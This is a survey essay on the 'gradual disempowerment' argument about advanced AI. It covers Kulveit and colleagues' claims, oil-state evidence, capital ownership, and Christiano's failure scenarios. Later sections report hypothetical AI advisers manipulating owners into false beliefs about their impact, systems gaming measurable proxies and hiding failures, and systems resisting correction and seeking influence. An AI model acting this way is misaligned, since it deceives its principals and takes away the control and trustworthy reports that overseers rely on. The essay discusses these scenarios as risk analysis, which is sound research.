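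The fourth claim adds a cause that would operate even if people remained indispensable. Media companies already make money from content that people watch compulsively and later wish they hadn't. An AI system that is better at making such content will earn more and do more harm, even though viewers are as free as before to switch off. This resembles Christiano's worry about measurable targets that only stand in for what people care about. The fourth claim by itself supports a conclusion about bad outcomes. Showing that people would also lose influence requires another step, such as 80,000 Hours' suggestion that addictive content may develop into persuasion technology that shapes elections.

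### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder and an extreme outcome for each of the economy, culture and the state. In the milder one, relative disempowerment, people lose influence without getting poorer. Absolute disempowerment, the extreme one, puts their basic needs and freedoms at risk.

In the relative version, the economy keeps growing and people may be better off than they are today. But more and more of the growth goes into AI operations, and what human customers want has less and less effect on what the economy produces. A family could move to a larger house every decade while household spending as a whole fell from most of the economy to a negligible share. In the absolute version, people can no longer afford the basics.

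For culture, Kulveit and colleagues draw a comparison with Indigenous cultures that flourish but remain marginal within a larger society. People can have a rich language, music and ceremonial life while others decide what appears on national television and in most schools. The comparison shows that a culture can be worth having without being influential, but it is weak evidence that people can lose influence and still live well. Indigenous peoples who lost influence over the societies around them usually lost land too, and many still have shorter lives than their neighbours.

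In the relative version, the state is efficient and may provide better services than any government does now, but citizens cannot steer it. In the absolute version, it also no longer has to respect their freedoms.

The relative version fits awkwardly with the paper's definition of disempowerment. The family with the larger house can command resources in the ordinary sense. The definition covers them only if "meaningfully" means something like commanding enough resources to affect where the economy is going. Hardly anyone can do that alone even today, but billions of consumers and voters do it together. So the loss in the relative version is collective, and a person might not notice it in daily life.

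### Why a remedy in one system leans on another

The fifth claim is meant to explain why people would not simply repair whichever system was failing. Suppose wages collapse and a country responds by taxing AI companies and paying every citizen an income. Citizens can still buy things, so firms still respond to them. But citizens' spending power now comes from the state, so it depends on whether they can still steer the state. They might write the payment into the constitution, but that protects it only while judges, officials and voters go on believing in the constitution, which depends on culture. If AI systems write most of what people read and watch, protecting the culture will take regulation, which again depends on whether citizens can steer the state.

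Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that profit from replacing people with AI to spend part of that profit on shaping policy and public opinion, which would let them replace more people and profit further.

Kulveit's follow-up essay, *gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, describes how experts who study one system tend to assume that another system, which they know less well, will solve the problem. An economist may count on the state to redistribute income, for example, while a political scientist counts on a prosperous public to defend democracy. If everyone reasons this way, nobody checks whether the solution exists. Some readers of the essay agreed with the diagnosis but wanted more detail, since the paper mostly illustrates single mechanisms with small examples. They suggested working out what a particular state might look like in five years, or what cheap machine thinking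 would do to a democracy.

Dependence between systems can also spread improvements. A government that answers to its voters can protect wages, and well-paid citizens can support newspapers and parties that keep the government answering to them. So the fifth claim alone doesn't show that people's position will get worse. The argument also needs a cause that weakens their position in all the systems at roughly the same time, so that it isn't strong enough in any one system to help restore it in the others. AI might do this, because the same models can replace clerks, journalists and civil servants, whereas earlier machines mostly replaced people in one trade after another.

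### Taking away one loss at a time

Suppose AI makes everyone comfortable and they stay that way. This does not answer the relative version, which already describes people as comfortable. Kulveit and colleagues say that even this outcome would be "an enormous loss of human potential". They are therefore asserting a loss of influence, and they treat a fall in welfare as a later effect.

The extinction claim fails the same test. Kulveit and colleagues say that disempowerment could plausibly lead to extinction because it would be global and permanent, and because human flourishing requires substantial resources. If nobody becomes worse off, nobody dies for lack of resources. Even if people do become worse off, the reasoning is incomplete. People need much less to survive than to flourish, so they would die out for lack of resources only if whoever held the resources left them very little.

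Removing the loss of economic relevance weakens the argument more. If firms and states still needed people, the third claim would never apply, and the argument would rest on the fourth, with whatever support the fifth gave it. The loss of economic relevance is therefore the main cause of disempowerment in this argument. If the premises are true, the conclusion follows even if operators keep control of their AI systems throughout.

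Sienicki and Sienicki accept that people could remain numerous and prosperous while permanently losing influence over civilisation's direction, and they count this as a possible existential outcome. But the loss must also be extensive enough to curtail humanity's future, and judging whether it is requires deciding which forms of influence matter. 80,000 Hours points out that some versions of apparent disempowerment could look like utopia, with people flourishing in a society that benevolent AI systems manage and fundamentally control. Humanity might even choose to hand over the future to AI successors it considered worthy. 80,000 Hours sees the risk as people handing over control unintentionally, in a way few of them would endorse.

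Kulveit and colleagues separate these notions less strictly than the test does. Within a few paragraphs, their summary moves from human control to human influence, then to loss of control of civilisation and to welfare. Switching between control and influence is harmless, because by "control" of civilisation they mean people's combined influence over it, and no premise depends on whether an operator can switch off a machine.

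The step to the sixth claim needs more care, because it infers that people cannot influence the systems from the systems' failure to produce what people want. Either can occur without the other, as in the cases of the invaded citizens and the well-kept ward. But the argument can avoid this step, since the third claim is already that people become less able to align the systems, which is a loss of influence whatever the outcomes.

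The ambiguity in implicit alignment can't be avoided in this way. If the powerful don't need people, they have less reason to treat them well, but this is a loss of human influence only if people had influence before, and anyone in the position of the oxen had none. The argument needs to show that people's usefulness has given them real bargaining power, and that their legal rights would not protect their influence without it. The usual evidence is the record of rentier states, which live on oil or minerals and need little from their citizens.

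### Would aligned AI systems raise the alarm?

When the paper appeared, several AI safety researchers objected that solving intent alignment would largely prevent disempowerment. People with capable AI systems that tried to help them could ask what a proposed law or company structure would lead to. If the answer was their own disempowerment, they would choose something else. On this view, a society would drift into disempowerment only if its AI systems misled people or were not very good at foreseeing trouble.

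Some of these critics went further and argued that people could keep their influence even if they did not cooperate. Each person or group could have an AI representative that gathered resources and then let its owners decide how to use them. It would gather resources as effectively as any rival's representative because it could copy any strategy that worked for somebody else.

One of the paper's authors acknowledged that the paper had not directly addressed the objection, and agreed that aligning AI systems with their designers' intentions might be enough. But the author worried that good advice for each party does not remove the conflict between them. If several small states in an arms race each had a brilliant AI diplomat, the diplomats might negotiate an end to the race. They might also invent more sophisticated ways of committing to threats, or the weaker states might refuse a complicated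 agreement for fear that it would eventually disempower them. The reply left open whether such problems become easier or harder as everyone gets smarter together.

In an analogy from the same exchange, some of the monkeys in a valuable forest have human representatives who sincerely argue for them in the nearby city. The representatives can see the city growing towards the forest, but they sometimes earn less than people who work only for themselves, and over time they become a small and weak constituency. Taxes and rents rise, and eventually even the monkeys who own shares have to sell them and then run out of money. All the representatives were loyal, so the story illustrates an outcome that the authors think intent alignment might not prevent. How good the analogy is depends on why the representatives earn less.

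In a simple model of that question, two teams of people and AI systems compete. Team A tells its AI systems to make the team as powerful as possible. Team B gives the same instruction but requires that its people stay in charge. A defender of the argument predicted that A would survive, but that its people would no longer be in power. A critic answered that B's AI systems could gather power in exactly the same way and still let B's people decide how to use it in the long run. The critic added that keeping the people alive would take a tiny fraction of the resources, and that making sure the AI systems were trustworthy might delay B by perhaps a month.

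A lot depends on whether keeping people in charge uses up resources once or repeatedly. If Team B loses a tenth of its resources once, it remains nine-tenths the size of Team A. If it instead loses 1% relative to A every year, it will be at about 37% of A's size after a century and below 1% after five centuries. AI could make the yearly gap much larger. Critics think a one-time effort is enough to get AI systems that stay loyal and keep their successors loyal. Defenders expect the losses to continue, because checking that an AI system is trustworthy takes a lot of resources each time, and rivals who skip the check will move faster. Nobody has good evidence yet about which side is right.

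Warnings may also fail to change what people do. Governments have had detailed scientific warnings about climate change for decades and have done much less than the warnings called for. An AI system that follows the wishes of a user who would rather not hear bad news is still intent-aligned, at least in a narrow sense. The system also may not be working for an individual. "Gradual Disempowerment" stresses that companies and governments, not private individuals, develop and deploy most AI systems, and that chief executives and prime ministers often serve their institutions as much as they control them. An AI system aligned with an institution could then help it drift away from everyone's interests, including its leader's.

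### Power in a few human hands

A second group of critics, which overlaps with the first, accepts that most people could lose their influence but doubts that everyone would. Shareholders, directors and politicians want to keep their power, and each can act to keep it without coordinating with the others. If people still own the AI-run companies, they receive the profits and choose how to spend them. One critic asked for a single story, plausible at every step, in which power passed to AI systems whose goals no human endorsed. The story would have to explain why shareholders lost their purchasing power and why no politician could win an election by pointing out that people were starving while the machines built monuments.

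*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* reaches a similar conclusion. It holds that the most convincing versions of the argument either rely on misaligned AI or end with power concentrated among humans. It treats gradual disempowerment as a useful way of looking at those two dangers rather than as an important third one.

In reply, one of the authors said that owners already know very little about what their companies do, and that many chief executives don't understand most of what happens inside them. AI might make companies easier to oversee, or their speed and scale might make it harder. The author expected much of the damage to come from competition among firms, where no single decision is obviously bad. An executive who notices the company doing something harmful to keep up with its competitors can close a department, but this doesn't stop the competitors. Another reply conceded that the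 paper should perhaps have included deliberate power grabs. It added that the slower things change, the harder it is to distinguish someone seizing power from someone focusing on growth to avoid being outcompeted.

These replies make it believable that many owners would be careless with their power. They do not explain why *all* of them would stay careless once it was obvious what they stood to lose, so the objection seems right about the paper's strongest conclusion. The six claims support the view that most people will lose influence more strongly than the view that humanity as a whole will. A ruling group might still lose control later. If several rulers compete, the pressure that led companies to replace their workers could lead the rulers to hand more decisions to AI and spend less on their subjects. But this is a further prediction, and it again depends on whether keeping people in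 charge is a continuing disadvantage.

For the billions of people outside the ruling group, it might make little difference whether humans or machines were in charge. But it does affect whether the outcome counts as "existential". Some critics hold that humanity's potential survives, strictly speaking, as long as some people direct the future, even if they are one billionaire and a circle of followers. Others think it perverse to call that fulfilling human potential. Sienicki and Sienicki note that the classification depends partly on whose interests count, and the paper's premises about economic incentives cannot settle this.

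### Would people put up with it?

The six claims describe pressures on companies and states but leave fairly open what the people who lose out would do. Two papers from 2026 address this question from opposite directions.

*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) tries to supply a missing mechanism. Governments tend to focus on conspicuous problems of little consequence and neglect serious ones that attract less notice. The paper argues that this habit itself produces disempowerment, and rejects the usual view that the remedy is to manage attention better. On this account, once advanced AI systems allocate resources according to what is conspicuous, human deliberation looks slow next to an algorithm, and institutions come to see human judgment as a bottleneck and remove it. The change becomes irreversible when nobody can effectively contest a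 decision. This explains why an institution might want to remove people, but not why the people would let it.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that they often would not. The critique, published in August 2026, covers Kulveit and colleagues and the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who describes smaller AI harms accumulating until society collapses. Jedlička credits both with bringing politics, economics and culture into the study of AI risk, but objects that in their scenarios every feedback loop makes matters worse and the public looks on as society slides towards catastrophe. Kulveit and colleagues discuss open conflict only in passing, assuming that an AI-equipped security apparatus would prevent a revolution.

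History gives reasons to expect more resistance than this. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the early 1830s. Opponents of AI have gone on hunger strike and tried to poison training data, and the Writers Guild of America used its 2023 strike to demand rules on AI. Jedlička adds that the workers now at risk are often highly skilled and may be better at organising. If the public blames AI for layoffs that were really due to a company's own bad decisions, the political consequences are much the same as if AI had caused them.

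People as well as machines would oppose the resistance. Jedlička imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists", whose jobs and incomes depend on the AI industry, facing "anti-AI radicals" who have lost work or autonomy to it. AI would also spread at different speeds in Europe, China and the United States because their institutions differ, which makes a single, global slide into disempowerment less likely. The response to AI might eventually become strong enough to redirect its development, perhaps before the most advanced systems exist. Jedlička calls this a "social singularity". If many people believe a prediction of disempowerment, their response could help prevent it.

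The critique shows that the scenario assumes a smooth transition, but it does not show that resistance would succeed. Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, that present protests are too small to halt the spread of AI, and that a failed uprising can strengthen the existing order for decades. Events might follow the gradual scenario for a long time before any revolt, and could still end in the kind of disempowerment Kulveit and colleagues describe.

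The timing of the resistance may be decisive, because much of it depends on bargaining power that people will lose if the third claim is right. The Writers Guild could strike because the studios still needed writers. If the studios had already replaced them, the union would have had to rely on sympathy, votes or sabotage. Regional differences raise a similar problem, because a country that adopts AI cautiously protects its citizens' influence only if it can compete with less cautious countries.

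Resistance also seems to be a better safeguard against absolute disempowerment than against the relative kind, because comfortable people have less to rebel against. Jedlička expects hostile movements to form if governments fail to address the losses through redistribution, protected roles or other measures, and suggests that the European Union's tradition of social security may let it avoid some of the tension. Psychologists have found that people also resist threats to freedoms they value, whatever their income, and Jedlička expects this reaction too. But Jedlička also predicts that other people will grow attached to AI companions and carers and defend them.

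## Whether people who are no longer needed as workers lose influence

The gradual disempowerment argument depends on people losing influence once firms and governments no longer need their work, taxes or cooperation. They might keep it through something else they have, such as savings or a vote.

### How much of the economy runs through people

Kulveit and colleagues note that about 60% of US GDP goes to pay for labour, as it has for over a century, and that consumer spending comes to about 70% of GDP. (The two figures can't be added together, because GDP counts the same output once as income and once as spending.) People earn money by making things and spend it on things that other people make. In *What remains scarce after AGI*, Imas and Trammell (2026) also put wages' share of income at around 60%, and they find it surprising that this share has lasted through the Industrial Revolution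 and all the automation since.

That stability is some reason to expect that people will keep finding paid work. But like the record of economic growth, it comes from a period when firms always needed people.

Neither figure measures influence directly. Consumer spending is measured in money, so a household that spends ten times as much has ten times the weight. Some of that spending already comes from pensions, benefits and investments, which people can receive without having a job.

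### What people can withhold

Wages give people influence first through what they buy, and Kulveit and colleagues think ordinary spending steers the economy much more than deliberate acts such as boycotts do. But a bakery responds to a customer who lives on dividends or a state benefit just as it does to one who earns a wage, so people without jobs could keep this kind of influence if other income replaced their wages.

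AI workers would make strikes useless. They would also weaken the pressure people put on an industry by refusing to work in it for moral reasons, because the industry could use machines instead. An income from elsewhere would not make up for either loss of influence.

Kulveit and colleagues cite the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive largely because they relied on their populations for labour, taxes and soldiers. A government that lives on income tax does better when its citizens are skilled and healthy, and it can't easily ignore people whose cooperation it needs to collect that tax. If AI companies paid most of the tax, the government would have more reason to look after them.

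Rulers also have to avoid provoking the families of their soldiers and police officers, and a soldier can refuse to fire. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) gives an ancient example of technology changing who matters in war. Bronze was so scarce that only a small elite could have bronze weapons, and that elite dominated the battlefield in chariots. Iron made it possible to equip large armies of foot soldiers, after which power spread more widely and economic inequality fell. Armed drones could have the opposite effect if a few people could command large numbers of them.

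Most people pay their taxes and obey the law without being forced, and no government could afford to force them all. AI surveillance could make it cheap to detect and punish those who refuse, even if everyone still had a job.

AI would probably not close all these routes at once. Drago and Laine expect it to replace office workers first, because robotics is further behind. For some years, then, a government might need few clerks but many soldiers, police officers and electricians, and office workers who could no longer threaten to strike could still bring the government down. The argument that people who lose their jobs also lose influence is much more convincing once machines can also fight and keep order.

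### Two essays about capital

Laine had made the central argument a few months earlier in *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* (2024), published under the pen name L Rudolf L. It answers people who expect money to stop mattering once AI can do nearly all work. "Capital" here covers factories, data centres and software as well as the money that buys them.

At present, talent is hard to buy. Jeff Bezos founded the rocket company Blue Origin two years before SpaceX began, and it had much more money for most of its history, yet SpaceX has achieved far more. Rich investors have to find and recognise gifted people and persuade them to join, which gives those people some power over the investors. An AI that does research, however good, could be copied by anyone who can pay for the computers to run it. Money would then buy results more easily than ever, and people without money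 would lose the main thing they can now offer in exchange.

L Rudolf L worries about a society that can no longer change because nobody can start with nothing and become powerful. Given sufficiently strong AI, L Rudolf L does not see a lack of material comfort as the danger, and assumes for most of the argument that governments pay everyone a basic income. Even charity might be enough to keep people comfortable. If American billionaires gave 1% of their wealth to foreigners, their wealth would have to double 16 times before the gift came to $500,000 for every person on Earth, which would not take long if the economy doubled every few months. L Rudolf L allows that comfort could be at risk if growth were slower or if the transition disempowered much of the world.

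This essay therefore claims that people will lose their influence, and the chance of gaining any, because they will lose their economic relevance. Evidence that people will live comfortably does not count against this claim, because the essay already assumes they will.

Drago and Laine include a revised version of the essay in *The Intelligence Curse* but make a broader claim. They argue that powerful organisations look after ordinary people because people bring in taxes or profits, and because they can threaten the organisation's hold on power by voting or revolting. The "intelligence curse" is the weakening of the first reason when AI brings in the money instead. Parents may still want human teachers, for example, but a state that no longer profits from educated workers has less reason to pay for schools.

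Drago and Laine predict that, by default, ordinary people "will not be able to support themselves" and will at best depend on charity from the powerful. Rising living standards would be evidence against this prediction about welfare. But Drago and Laine also describe a best case that resembles a richer, more unequal and more static Norway, where everyone lives very well but hardly anyone without capital can affect the wider world. They regard this as a serious loss too. Showing that everybody would stay comfortable would therefore refute their default forecast, but not their concern about lost influence, which applies in both cases.

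### What happened in oil states

The name "intelligence curse" comes from the "resource curse", the idea that countries rich in oil or minerals end up worse governed. A rentier state can tax its citizens very little, and they may then demand less of it. It can also use its oil money to keep the army and other important groups loyal. Such states are the closest thing there is to a test of whether rulers who don't need people's work stop listening to them.

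Political scientists have disagreed about whether oil has this effect. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, objected that earlier studies had compared different countries over fairly short periods, so some lasting feature of the oil countries might explain both their oil dependence and their lack of democracy. They assembled data going back to 1800, controlled for such lasting differences, and found no systematic evidence of a resource curse.

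Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and concluded that this was right only until the 1970s. Few countries produced much oil before then. As late as 1949, only four produced more than $100 worth per person a year, in 2007 dollars. Foreign companies also kept most of the profits from the developing world's oil, until governments began to receive the money themselves by nationalising the industry or forcing better terms on the companies. Between 1940 and 1980, oil producers and other countries became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, the other countries did so at more than twice the rate of oil producers, or five times the rate if only countries with more than $500 of oil per person are counted as producers.

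The timing supports the rentier explanation in particular, since what changed in the 1970s was who received the money. It isn't conclusive, because much else in world politics changed around 1980, but later reviews are mostly consistent with the explanation. Ross (2015) found robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian regimes last longer. Ahmadov (2013), in *Oil, Democracy, and Context*, combined the results of existing studies and found a negative association between oil and democracy that varied notably between regions. Schmoll and Swenson, in *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse*, report that scholars still disagree about whether the curse exists, but also see substantial evidence that oil wealth stabilises authoritarian rule.

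Most of this evidence is about people who had little say to begin with and failed to gain more. Kulveit and colleagues' argument also requires that people who already have a say can lose it, and the oil record supports this much less strongly. Drago and Laine summarise Masi and Ricciuti's *Oil discoveries and democracy* as finding that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. Bergougui and Murshed (2020), who studied 100 developing countries, found signs of a resource curse when they did not control for existing institutions that promote democracy. In Guyana, where oil companies recently made enormous discoveries, Swenson and Schmoll's *Ballots over Barrels* concludes that oil has not transformed politics in the way resource-curse theory predicts.

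Norway is the usual example of a democracy that handled oil well. It was already a stable democracy with a capable civil service when it found oil, and its oil fund is now worth over $300,000 per citizen. But oil provides only about 30% of the state's revenue, so Norway still depends heavily on people who work and pay tax, and no established democracy has yet tried to function without them.

Among autocracies, Drago and Laine compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea, using work by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. The two countries had similar oil and gas income per person, slightly above $8,000 a year between 1995 and 2014, and each had kept the same autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, although Omanis did not get to choose who governed them. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263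 to 109, and most people remained very poor.

Citizens of oil states may have had another kind of influence, through the threat of revolt. Eibl and Hertog argue that autocrats with oil money build welfare states when that threat is credible, as Oman's rulers did. If so, the threat mattered more than whether the oil industry needed Omani workers. Drago and Laine doubt that people could rely on such threats in future, because a frightened ruler can go back to repression once the danger has passed, and AI would make rebellions easier to detect and put down.

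Migrant workers in the Gulf, like the engineer in the dictatorship, are needed but have no influence. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, foreigners do most of the work, yet they cannot vote and the state can deport them if they strike. Citizens are treated far better, although they do much less of the work.

Oil states still need people to run the ministries and staff the army, and their rulers know that the oil may run out. Drago and Laine expect the resource curse to be stronger with AI because neither limit would apply. They may be right, but no oil state has been in the situation they describe.

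### Living on capital

*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* accepts that people will stop earning wages but denies that humanity will lose its economic power as a result. If AI systems are property and earn nothing, all income goes to the humans who own capital. If AI systems do earn wages, they can be copied so cheaply that competition may push their pay down to the cost of the computers they run on, leaving them nothing to save. If they earn more than that, governments could tax their income at over 50% and give the money to people. AI advisers could also invest people's savings as skilfully as anyone else's.

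The essay predicts that power will end up concentrated among a few humans, partly because only a small fraction of people own much capital.

In the comments on *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, Kulveit mainly argued in reply that incomes from capital or from taxes on AI would be less secure than they look. Investors might find it hard to hold investments that represent the whole economy while it was changing radically. Another commenter noted that most people in the United States and Canada could not legally invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI at the time. A defender of the objection answered that such rules restrict AI systems at least as much as people, so they would favour the humans who were allowed to invest.

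Kulveit also applied the paper's worry about relying on the state for redistribution to property, since the state has to enforce property rights. The essay's author asked what would change, since property already depends entirely on the state. One answer in the thread was that wages limit the damage when the state fails to protect what people own, because a worker who loses all their savings can keep earning, while a pensioner who loses their pension may starve.

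As a partial solution, the author suggested that a government could tax AI, give everyone a sum of money, and require them to invest it and spend only the returns. People would then rely less often on the state to do the right thing, because their income wouldn't need approval in every budget. However, a government that could cancel a benefit might also be able to seize the investments.

Kulveit's last point was that people could receive income in name while having little say in how it was collected or used. The British tax authority is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs and descends from officials who collected customs in about the thirteenth century, when the king had a large say in how revenue was collected and used. A commenter objected that English kings lost their powers through something more like a takeover than gradual disempowerment, since Charles I was beheaded and James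 II was overthrown. The objection is fair about how the change happened, but the example still shows that someone can hold a title to revenue long after losing control of it.

### A worked example

Suppose people's wealth starts at 100 and grows by 2% a year, while wealth that AI systems manage for their own purposes starts at 1 and grows by 20% a year. After *t* years, the first is 100 × 1.02^*t* and the second is 1.2^*t*.

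| Year | People's wealth | AI-run wealth | People's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 99% |
| 10 | 122 | 6 | 95% |
| 20 | 149 | 38 | 79% |
| 30 | 181 | 237 | 43% |
| 40 | 221 | 1,470 | 13% |
| 50 | 269 | 9,100 | 3% |

People hold more than half of all wealth until year 28 but only about 3% after 50 years, when they are 2.7 times richer than at the start. Their wealth grows by 2% every year, so nobody could tell from that growth alone that their share was falling. They never become poorer in this example, though they might if spending from the second pool raised the price of something they needed, such as land.

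Now suppose that people own the second pool and decide what it is for. After 50 years they have about 9,370, roughly 93 times what they started with, and their share is 100%. The calculation doesn't depend on how many people have jobs, so everyone could be unemployed in this version and keep all the influence that wealth brings. In the first version, people's share could fall to 3% even if everyone had a job and a rising wage.

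The first version also assumes that people can't invest in whatever is growing at 20%. If they could put their original 100 into the same assets, both pools would grow equally fast and people would keep their 99% share forever. The capital-ownership objection is in effect that they could. Kulveit's point that it is hard to invest in a changing economy is a reason to think many could not.

A tax helps too. If the state takes half of the AI-run pool's growth each year and gives it to people, who invest it at their usual 2%, they have about 413 after 50 years and the AI-run pool has about 117. Their share is then 78%, and it keeps falling but never drops below 55%. But the AI-run pool would have reached 9,100 untaxed, so a rival country that did not tax its AI systems would have a much larger one. For this reason, Drago and Laine expect competition between states to discourage generous redistribution.

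### Owning capital and directing it

People may own capital and still have no influence over how it is used. Someone with non-voting shares in an AI company could become very rich while the company ignored their wishes. If everyone were in that position, the people in the example could own all 9,370 and have no more influence than when they owned 269.

In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) rank proposals for sharing the gains from AI by how much control they give people over the capital. A basic income gives people very little control, since they can only vote for politicians who regulate and tax the companies. With a sovereign wealth fund, the state also votes as a shareholder and receives dividends wherever a company moves. Under "universal basic capital", citizens own shares themselves and can vote them directly. The ranking is rough, because a democratic fund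 that used its votes aggressively might give citizens more say than millions of scattered shareholdings would.

The most extreme scheme Trammell and Ho imagine would give each citizen some valuable equipment and a device that can direct it, shut it down or even destroy it. They admit that this may sound cartoonish and would be very dangerous if done badly. But unlike any of the financial schemes, it would restore people's ability to stop production by refusing to take part, as strikers do now.

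Trammell and Ho also give a reason why such measures may be unnecessary. Almost every developed country already makes large payments to people whose labour is not highly valued, especially the elderly. Taxpayers sustain this arrangement by funding a legal system that punishes anyone who stops paying, and in principle it could continue indefinitely. But, as with the retired woman's pension, these payments come from societies that still need most people's work, and receiving them does not by itself give anyone influence over where the money comes from.

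Who owns and directs capital will therefore matter a great deal when AI replaces most work, and L Rudolf L doubts that governments will choose to spread it widely. According to *The Great Leveler*, a history that L Rudolf L cites, only total war, revolution, state collapse and plague have greatly reduced inequality. L Rudolf L urges people to secure what they can while states still need them. Jobs do matter to the dispute here, because most people own little capital and their work is their main means of bargaining for a share of it.

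## Influence-seeking AI and the loss of control

A shareholder may have the full legal right to direct her capital but be unable to do so because she can't find out how it is being used. Suppose she wants to spend part of her fortune on fighting malaria. Her AI adviser learned by trial and error from clients' ratings of its reports, and nothing in its training depended on whether fewer children caught malaria. It sends her maps, photographs and falling case numbers, which she rates highly, and her portfolio grows every year. She can check the reports only by asking another adviser trained the same way.

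Christiano's *What failure looks like* contains a brief version of this case, in which investors "own" shares in increasingly profitable companies and sometimes try to use the profits to affect the world. Eventually their advisers manipulate them into falsely thinking they have had an impact. Giving every citizen voting shares would not help much, because people would vote based on the same misleading reports.

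In Part I of the post, AI systems get so good at hitting measurable targets that people gradually lose the ability to steer society. In Part II, some AI systems come to seek influence for themselves, and human control ends abruptly. Both parts describe a world that has failed to solve intent alignment. In the discussion below the post, Christiano said that in his median outcome people solve it well enough to avoid catastrophe.

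### Easy goals and hard goals

Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages, count which ones work and send more of those. Helping Bob decide whether electing Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants requires understanding the question, because there is no comparable result to count. Christiano lists five pairs of goals that differ in this way.

| Easy to measure | Hard to measure |
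|---|---|
| Persuading someone | Helping them find out what is true |
| Reducing their feeling of uncertainty | Increasing their knowledge |
| Improving their reported life satisfaction | Helping them live a good life |
| Reducing reported crime | Preventing crime |
| Increasing their wealth on paper | Increasing their effective control over resources |

The goals on the left were easier to pursue long before AI. Machine learning widens the gap because it works by trying many things and doing more of whatever scores well, so it helps most with goals that can be scored.

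The last pair, wealth on paper and effective control over resources, bears on whether people who live off capital would keep their influence. Wealth on paper is a figure in an account, while effective control means deciding what people and machines do with resources. People could own all the world's wealth on paper and still have close to no effective control if they could not tell what their companies were doing.

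Christiano expects proxies to fail in this way across society. In his scenario, companies at first profit by serving their customers, and later mostly by manipulating them, capturing regulators and stealing. Law enforcement systems designed to reduce complaints end up suppressing complaints and hiding their own failures. People now do a lot to steer society by thinking and talking about the future they want, but he expects this to have less and less influence compared with reasoning that has improved through constant trial and error.

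Police figures can overstate a fall in crime. *Clarifying "What failure looks like"* (Clarke, 2020) describes CompStat, a system that American police departments use to track crime and police activity, and that affects officers' promotion and pay. It made cities much safer at first, but officers began to misreport crimes. In New York one year, reported crime was down 80%, while officers said in interviews that the real fall was about 40%.

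For a while, people would notice such problems, choose better measures and ban the worst abuses. Christiano thinks this will eventually become too hard for human reasoning, so people will have to choose the remedies by trial and error too, again using some measurable target. His later *Another (outer) alignment failure story* describes that stage. People are making a great deal of money, and the US defence establishment's top priority is to keep the boom going as fast at home as in China. But nobody can judge a factory design any more, because nobody understands what the robots are doing or why.

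Part I describes an existential catastrophe only if people can never regain their influence, since it does not involve extinction. Clarke gives several reasons why the loss might be permanent. A company or country that gave up the systems on its own would fall behind, and those who profited from them would lobby against limits. People would also honestly disagree about whether anything was wrong. After the medical and law schools had closed, there would be too few human doctors and lawyers to take over from the machines. The systems might also resist changes that would lower their scores. The AI researcher Rohin Shah, commenting on Clarke's analysis, thought this resistance and the loss of human skills were the main reasons to expect the change to be permanent.

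### Richer, with less say

Part I would still end with people unable to steer society even if nobody ever became poorer. Christiano expects the gains in wealth to be real for a while, but says that by the time humanity spreads through the stars, our present values will be one fairly weak force among many. He is claiming that people lose control of society's direction and keep only a little influence over it; any fall in welfare would be a later effect.

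The economist Robin Hanson instead treated Christiano's AI systems as agents in the economic sense, meaning people paid to act for somebody else, in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, a 2019 post on his blog Overcoming Bias. Agents can earn "agency rents", extra income they get because their employer can't see everything they know and do, as when a builder pads a bill. Hanson thought it plausible that these rents would grow in proportion to the work, so that people who got twice as much from their agents would lose about twice as much to them and still come out ahead. He took Christiano to be predicting rents so large that people would end up far worse off, and said he knew of nothing in the large literature on agency that supported this.

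*What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (Carlier and Davidson, 2020) reports Christiano's view that AI probably makes people richer in absolute terms, and that they become worse off only if they later come into conflict with the AI systems. The trouble, he said, is that we also "care about our fraction of influence over the future". He compared the situation to the rise of China, which makes Americans richer unless it leads to a conflict.

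This argument only requires AI systems to take ordinary rents, meaning that they keep some of what they earn for their own purposes. If a system earns 100 for its owner and keeps 10, the owner has 90. If it earns 1,000 and keeps 100, the owner has 900, ten times as much. But people, who once held all the wealth, now hold nine-tenths of it, and the AI systems' share could grow if they save more than people do.

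Hanson had mentioned a "well-known" worry that AI systems could earn more than people, accumulate capital and become more influential, but said that this was not what Christiano feared. After Christiano's clarification, the two worries look very similar. Hanson was therefore criticizing a prediction about welfare that Christiano does not make.

Skeptics may still find the economics of agency useful. Carlier and Davidson point out that AI systems that earned almost no rents would have few resources for influencing the future. Rents tend to rise as tasks become more complex and harder to monitor, but competition lowers them, and AI systems are easy to copy. It is unclear how these effects balance, partly because economists have rarely studied agents more capable than their employers. Carlier and Davidson found only two papers in which the employer was the less rational party.

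Hanson also imagined a twelve-year-old king or queen choosing advisers, and doubted that cleverer advisers would leave the child worse off. A critic replied that advisers have deposed many child rulers, such as Edward V of England, whose protector took the throne as Richard III. These examples are weaker than they look, because advisers have deposed many adult monarchs too. Only a higher rate among children would show that the gap in ability was to blame. But the examples illustrate Christiano's point that the main loss may come after the agent has done its job, when it uses what it has gained.

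Clarke found that readers disagreed about how bad the world of Part I would be, and set out four possibilities. In the worst, people slowly die out, as insects do when nobody protects them. In another, medicine has cured disease and ageing, but people spend their lives in addictive and unrewarding virtual worlds. In the other two, life is better than today, although humanity uses only part of what the universe offers. Clarke thinks Christiano meant one of these two better worlds. One researcher who defended Part I also imagined everyone leading great lives without much control over the future, but found that none of about six colleagues pictured it that way. Humanity has lost control of its future in all four possibilities, though people's welfare differs enormously among them.

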